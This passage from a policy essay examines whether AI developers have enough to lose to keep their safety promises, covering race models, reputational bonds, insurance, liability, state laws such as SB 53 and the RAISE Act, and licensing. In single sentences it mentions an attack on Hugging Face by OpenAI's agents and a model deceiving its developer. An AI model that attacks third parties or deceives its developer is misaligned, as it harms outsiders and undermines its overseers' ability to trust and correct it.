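| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | None |

A larger lead makes the race safer because the leader can afford to be careful. Extra teams can make it more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. The race is also more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's precautions average 0.5 when nobody knows any team's capability and only 0.33 when everybody knows them all. AI developers publish test scores with most new models, so they are probably closer to full knowledge.

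The probabilities in the table are illustrative and are not forecasts about actual AI models. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single prize and a single choice of precautions, with no customers or regulators to punish a reckless team. They also treat every precaution as a delay, although precautions that make a model more reliable may help it sell.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) are more hopeful that companies can change their incentives. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, they argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other, share the benefits of cooperating and would all suffer if cooperation failed. They also think cooperation is more likely if a company loses little when another breaks the agreement and gains little by breaking it first. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time.

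The leading developers already share much of the damage from a serious accident. But some investors expect the leader to take most of the benefits, instead of the companies sharing them widely. Trust is probably the easiest of these conditions to improve, and outside evaluators could help. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, information about a competitor's capability made the race more dangerous, so it matters what evaluators tell companies about each other.

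Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) added penalties in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Developers in their model advance over many rounds towards a prize. Safe development is slower and more expensive, but unsafe development risks a disaster that would wipe out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy the most successful strategies. When the risk of disaster is moderate, unsafe strategies can spread even though everybody would be better off with safe ones.

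Punishing every unsafe developer helps in that case, but does harm when the risk is so low that society would benefit more from speed. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to pledge to be safe, and punished only those that broke their pledge. Over a short race, this produced good results at every level of risk they considered. The sanction slowed the offender down, so it was more like the FAA's cap on Boeing's production than like a fine.

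The model supports voluntary agreements only if somebody detects a broken pledge and imposes the penalty, which the White House Accord lacks.

### If there is no next round

A reputation restrains a firm only while the firm expects to need it later. If a developer expected to gain a lead so large that no competitor could catch up and no government could control the developer, it would have less reason to care what anybody thought afterwards. Economists call this the final-period problem.

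Even a moderate chance of such an ending makes a reputation less valuable. Let q be the chance each year that the race ends and reputation stops mattering. Then:

reputational bond = yearly premium × (1 − q) ÷ (r + q)

At an interest rate r of 10%, a premium of $100 million a year is worth $1 billion. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the race ends, that value falls to $267 million. A developer might then break a promise it would otherwise have kept, even if its customers would react just as strongly to the news.

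No developer has held a decisive lead so far. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business adoption in the spring of 2026, OpenAI was gaining ground by September, and in thezvi's opinion Anthropic again had the best model by late October. Companies can also use cheaper open-weight models. Developers should therefore expect to need their customers' trust for a long time.

But a developer's managers act on what they expect, and many people in the industry think AI will soon speed up its own development. If managers believe that a few months' lead could become permanent, the final period affects their decisions even if they are wrong. They would still have personal reasons to avoid a disaster, which would harm them and their families too. Those reasons are weaker if they are confident they can prevent one, or if they think a less careful competitor would otherwise win.

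### Harm beyond any company's assets

A catastrophe caused by AI could do more damage than any developer could pay for. The money Anthropic held at the end of June, plus the roughly $120 billion it raised in November from its listing and a private share sale, comes to about $250 billion. The company could not pay damages from the rest of its $1.5 trillion valuation, which is mostly expected profits that a catastrophe would probably destroy.

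Shareholders would lose those profits, though, so the valuation still gives them a reason to prevent an accident. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. If the accident would do $2 trillion of harm, the precaution is worth $20 billion to society and up to $15 billion to the shareholders, who cannot lose more than $1.5 trillion. They would pay for most of the precautions that would be worthwhile for society. If the accident would do $20 trillion of harm, the precaution is worth $200 billion to society but still only $15 billion to the shareholders. Developers this valuable are therefore judgment-proof mainly for the worst accidents, while smaller developers are also judgment-proof for much less harmful ones.

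Insurance does not fully protect developers from these losses. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. It added that it might not be able to insure some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. Its insurance has already fallen short on a smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that it did not fully cover.

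Insurers are also withdrawing from ordinary AI risks. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A developer without insurance has more of its own money at risk, which should make it more careful. But nobody inspects it to set a premium, whereas the nuclear insurer NEIL uses INPO's grades to set premiums. The people an uninsured developer harms may also not be compensated.

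### One company's accident

An accident at one developer could hurt the rest. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. Nuclear utilities were in a similar position after Three Mile Island and responded by inspecting one another.

It is unclear how much the public would blame all developers for one company's mistake. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investors reportedly still hoped to value Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, so they do not seem to have expected the incident to do the industry lasting damage. An accident that killed people could do lasting damage, because outsiders would have good reason to think that models built by similar methods had similar faults.

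This shared risk gives the most valuable developers a reason to want every developer to be careful, but a small developer with little to lose could still cause the accident. If an accident at a company worth $10 billion cut the value of OpenAI and Anthropic by a fifth, their shareholders would lose $550 billion, while the small company's owners could lose at most $10 billion. The large developers therefore have a legitimate reason to support rules for smaller ones, as well as a commercial reason to want rules that keep them out of the market.

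Trout expects developers to take too little care, partly because of the threat of an AI version of Three Mile Island. He also thinks they invest too little in safety research, because they pay for it in advance and competitors share the benefit. He thinks market pressure works worst for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, and that insurers could help if governments intervened in the right way. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the race models and the share-price studies support much of his diagnosis without relying on insurance.

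Trout also points to overconfidence, which is common in young industries with many start-ups. The more companies that can release a dangerous model, the more likely one of them is to underestimate the danger, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging such a model safe. If they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. Larger penalties would lower that figure only if they made the companies check more carefully, because each company that released the model would believe the model was safe.

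## Laws and proposals that would give AI developers more to lose

Fines, audits, insurance and licences change different parts of the defection test. A fine adds to the loss from breaking a rule, an audit makes exposure more likely, and insurance makes a developer pay for some of its risk through premiums, years before any accident. American states have begun to penalise developers for breaking their own safety rules, but the fines are far smaller than what a developer could gain by breaking the rules. Most of the stronger measures are still proposals.

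### Fines for breaking one's own framework

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which the governor signed in September 2025, made safety frameworks a legal duty for companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a framework and comply with it. If a company doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

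New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the Act, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states had considered higher penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's earlier maximums were $10 million and $30 million, and an analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators there also started from $10 million.

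The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion, 3% would be about $2.4 billion.

A month's delay might cost Anthropic as much as $10 billion in sales, though probably less. The table shows how short a delay would cost a developer as much as the maximum fine:

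| Law | Maximum fine | If a month's delay costs $10bn | If a month's delay costs $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, per violation | $1m | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3m | 13 minutes | 2 hours |
| European Union | $2.4bn | 7 days | 73 days |

These figures assume that the authorities will certainly catch the developer. If the chance of getting caught is one in five, the times are a fifth as long. A developer might commit several violations at once, but California would have to prove 10,000 of them to match a $10 billion gain.

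The state laws may still have some effect, because they make a broken promise illegal. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors breach their duty if they knowingly let the company break the law, even when breaking it is profitable. A court's finding would also give customers and investors better evidence of a broken promise than a campaign group's report.

SB 53 also makes broken commitments more likely to be exposed. It forbids companies to mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks, and it protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share the reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Other employees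 who discover a danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. A developer in either state can also drop a rule before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Supporters can reply that both laws list ten subjects a framework must cover, and that New York requires a detailed description. However, neither law sets a minimum level of safety.

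*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would deal with this by having licensed outside bodies assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, as well as whether the companies follow them.

The European fines have a different weakness. Most of the leading developers are American, and the Commission may hesitate to fine them if the US government could retaliate with tariffs. But in September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, despite American threats over European technology rules.

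Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which should raise the chance that somebody notices a breach. Responsible Care's audits achieved little, but the most a company could lose by failing one was its certificate. If an auditor finds that an AI developer has broken its framework, California and New York can penalise the violation.

### Safety promises as advertising

The FTC can act against a company that breaks a public promise, even if no AI law applies, because American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices. In general, the FTC has to show that the company said or left out something likely to mislead, that a reasonable customer would have been misled, and that the point was important enough to affect the customer's choices.

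A developer might tell business customers that outside experts test every model before release, then release one without those tests. If customers chose the developer partly because of that claim, the FTC has a fairly ordinary deception case. The FTC would have more trouble with a promise to pause at some future date, because a company that sincerely meant to pause and later changed its mind did not necessarily deceive anyone. It might be deceptive, though, to leave the promise on its website after abandoning it.

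The law also protects customers more readily than bystanders. A promise to prevent biological attacks mainly benefits people who never buy the product, and a court might doubt that the promise influenced the customers who did.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. The penalty was 5,000 times California's maximum for one violation, but it came seven years after the order, and Facebook had made about $22 billion in profit the year before.

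Critics worry that this kind of enforcement will lead companies to make no promises at all. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by requiring large developers in California to publish a framework. The FTC's discretion is harder to defend. The Cato Institute asks whether a good audit would protect a signatory of the White House Accord from legal action, and whether the government could impose sanctions before a court had ruled, neither of which is specified in the Accord.

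### Paying for harm without proof of carelessness

Liability, unlike fines for broken promises, depends on how much harm a company causes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning victims would not have to prove that the company was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability.

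Strict liability raises a developer's expected loss, but only up to the value of what the developer owns. In Shavell's model, strict liability can even work worse than a negligence rule when a company cannot pay for the harm it causes. But a negligence rule needs a good standard of care. Trout points out that courts in practice compare a company with its industry, so if every developer takes too few precautions, all of them may look reasonable.

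Weil would add punitive damages to smaller cases to account for harm too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage, and experts believe that one in every thousand such accidents would instead cause $1 trillion, far more than the developer could pay. If the developer paid an extra $1 billion for each small accident, it would bear the full expected cost of the risk, and it would pay before a catastrophe happened.

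A court would struggle to establish whether the ratio is one in a thousand or one in a million. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in this example they are 100 times the compensation. A legislature could authorise such awards by statute, though judges might still limit them.

Victims would also have to show that the model caused the harm. The blogger aashishreddy contrasts a reactor accident, where the cause is fairly clear, with a biological attack to which a model's answers contributed several steps earlier.

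### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that would have to pay for a catastrophe has a reason to inspect the developer first. Trout proposes that governments require each of the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophic risks. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. It could not be a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the company would then be inspecting itself.

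Ordinary insurers probably would not sell this much cover. Trout has talked with insurers and expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, and that the market would fail above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which the leading developers could easily afford. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual like the nuclear insurer NEIL. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to offer cover jointly, which would cost the developers more.

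The insurance cover hardly changes L for a company worth $1.5 trillion. It would mainly affect p, because the insurer would inspect the developer, and timing, because the developer would pay premiums every year.

But the insurer would lose at most $2 billion per policy, so it would have no direct financial reason to care whether an accident did $2 billion of harm or $2 trillion. Trout answers that beyond some level of damage, companies and insurers would not take many more precautions anyway. That seems reasonable for precautions against accidents in general, but less so for precautions that would only stop a large accident from becoming a catastrophe.

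Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that insurers would reward safety at all. They draw on cyber insurance, which officials once expected to make companies more secure. But insurers relied on long questionnaires that could not show whether a company had set up its defences properly. Most based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so spending more on security did little to reduce the premium. Insurers also failed to foresee the wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI even harder, because they have little data on past harm and the technology changes quickly.

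Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and refuse to cover companies that lack certain basic protections. Trout argues that even crude pricing can help, because developers that deploy more widely pay higher premiums. He also cites early nuclear insurers, whose estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation proved roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

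The nuclear example shows that insurers can price a rare risk with little data, but the reactors they insured changed little for decades. Schwarcz and Wolff seem right that an ordinary competitive insurance market would not make AI safer. Their objections apply less to a specialist mutual insurer that can send inspectors into the companies, although nobody has yet shown that such inspectors could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Both sides want laws that make companies report incidents, and insurers would need those reports in any case.

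### Making developers pay for each other's accidents

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a rule much like the nuclear industry's retrospective premium. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the other developers would have to pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on how risky its own business was.

Suppose developer A causes $600 billion of harm and can pay only $200 billion. Four competitors owe the remaining $400 billion. If there is a 1% chance each year that this happens, the rule has the following expected cost for them:

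| Competitor | Share | Payment after the accident | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $160bn | $1.6bn |
| C | 30% | $120bn | $1.2bn |
| D | 20% | $80bn | $0.8bn |
| E | 10% | $40bn | $0.4bn |

Suppose inspecting A would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of an accident. No competitor would pay for this alone, since even B would save only $800 million. But together the four would save $2 billion, so they have good reason to set up an inspection body and split the cost. Each also has reason to accept inspectors itself, because the others will not want to pay for its accidents either.

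Spreading the cost could make A less careful. Friedman's main remedy is to make A pay as much as it can before the others pay anything. He accepts that bankrupting a developer might be unwise if it were close to an important safety advance, or if a less careful company would buy its assets. In those cases, the others could lend A the money instead of giving it. He adds that victims already bear the cost when a developer can't pay, so the rule would move that cost to companies that can do something about it.

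The formula for the shares is a more serious problem. Friedman suggests using computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measure how large a developer is, not how careful it is, so a company that doubled its safety budget would owe the same amount. Schwarcz and Wolff make the same complaint about insurance premiums. Inspectors' grades would be a better basis for the shares, once those grades were reliable.

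The competitors might not be able to pay either. A bill of $40 billion would bankrupt many smaller developers, including careful ones. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this by capping what each reactor owner can owe, but a cap leaves any harm above it uncompensated. The competitors would also need some power over A. Without a regulator that could stop A from training or releasing models, they might know that A was dangerous but be unable to do anything about it.

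### Money posted in advance

Detailed proposals for AI developers to post bonds themselves are hard to find. If breaking a rule would gain a developer $1 billion and the chance of detection were one in five, a $5 billion bond would deter it, ignoring any delay before the bond is forfeited. The money would still earn interest, but if the developer could have earned five percentage points more by investing it in the business, the bond would cost $250 million a year.

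The advantage over a fine is that the developer cannot spend or lose the money before the penalty is due. But somebody has to decide whether the developer has broken the rule. A competitor might be too eager to say it has, and a government that relies on the developer's models might be too reluctant. The rule would also have to be clear enough for a neutral judge to apply, and few safety frameworks are that clear.

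The closest worked-out idea is the catastrophe bond, one of several layers of cover in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). Investors put up the full amount in advance and receive interest for taking the risk. If a specified disaster happens, their money goes towards the damage. This ensures that the money is available, but the investors lose it, not the developer. The bond gives the developer a reason to be careful only if investors charge reckless companies more, and investors have the same difficulty as insurers in telling which companies are reckless.

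### Privileges that a developer could lose

A government can also give developers something valuable and threaten to take it back. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models.

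Suppose this protection saves a developer $3 billion a year in expected damages. If the developer would lose its certificate for two years after breaking a rule, it has an extra $6 billion at stake. That is far more than any state fine, and the loss would begin as soon as the body withdrew the certificate.

But the developer is not liable for misuse while it holds the certificate, so the people harmed may go without compensation. If the certifying body never withdraws a certificate, developers will have less to lose than they do now. The argument for giving up liability is that it is slow and uncertain, while a certifier could require particular precautions in advance. This works only if the certifier is willing to enforce those precautions against the companies that pay it.

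As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), would make private regulation compulsory. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

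Competition could just as easily produce lenient regulators, as it seems to have done among credit rating agencies. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw the licence of any regulator that misses its targets. That gives the regulator something to lose and may work well for frequent harms such as fraud. But catastrophes are rare, so a lax regulator could meet its target for many years before anyone noticed it was lax.

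New York already has a limited form of licence. From 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But it does not lose that permission for breaking its safety framework. If it did, it would risk losing its sales in New York instead of paying a $1 million fine. Legislators would then have to limit how officials used the power. Cato describes export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a de facto market ban.

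### More to lose, more to hide

Every measure that increases what a company would lose if caught breaking its own rules also makes secrecy more valuable to it. Lowering the chance of getting caught by one percentage point is worth $10 million to a company that would lose $1 billion, and $1.5 billion to one that would lose $150 billion.

Cyber insurance shows how this can happen without anyone lying. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes prefer that investigators not record which protections a company lacked, because opponents might use the record in court. The company then faces less liability but learns less from the incident. Shared liability could make this worse. Under Friedman's proposal, competitors would pay only if a court held the first developer liable, so after an accident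 they would have a reason to help defend that developer.

Legislators can punish concealment separately and more heavily than the original mistake. Under current laws, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but failing to report carries the same maximum fine as other violations. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, mostly covering incidents that kill or injure people or do more than $1 billion of damage, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might well not have qualified.

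Companies would also report more incidents if they risked less by doing so. Both states keep incident reports out of public records and publish only combined, anonymous information, and a regulator could go further by reducing penalties for developers that come forward early. Keeping reports confidential has the same drawback as INPO's secret grades, since it removes any pressure from customers. That may be acceptable for near misses, but the public has a much stronger claim to know about accidents that harm outsiders.

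### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Several of these proposals depend on competitors acting together, and American competition law forbids many such agreements. The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow joint safety standards and outside audits, because courts weigh the benefits of such agreements against the harm to competition. He would still add an explicit exemption to the law.

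An agreement to release models more slowly would be much riskier, since it restricts what customers can buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association said cheap work endangered the public, but the court held that an association cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to slow down together would be defending their agreement with almost exactly the same argument.

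A federal law exempts the insurance business from much of antitrust law, which would give a mutual insurer some protection. But the exemption does not cover boycotts, so Trout warns that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. A modern version of the New York Clearing House would therefore need to publish its grounds for expulsion and probably let expelled members appeal to a public official.

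Congress could exempt developers' agreements on testing, incident reports and pauses from antitrust law, provided that a regulator approved each agreement and could observe the discussions. Developers could still use safety as an excuse to protect their profits, but this would be easier to spot with a regulator observing.

### Small companies and large bonds

Most start-ups could not afford a $5 billion bond, which would be a minor expense for a company worth over $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance has the same problem on a smaller scale. Large developers might therefore support heavy requirements partly because few newcomers could meet them.

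Exempting small companies creates a different problem, because a well-funded start-up may have the least to lose if something goes wrong. New York first defined large developers by the computing power they used, but then adopted California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. A start-up could therefore raise billions from investors, train a model as capable as the leaders' and have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed the threshold. SB 53 says that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks, but leaves them to later legislation.

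Trout suggests scaling the required insurance cover to how much a developer does, which would keep premiums affordable for small companies. Scaling it to what the model can do would be safer, since a small company with a dangerous model can cause as much harm as a large one. Some start-ups would then be unable to afford to release such a model. That would reduce competition, but otherwise the public would bear, unpaid, the risk of damage that the company cannot even partly insure.
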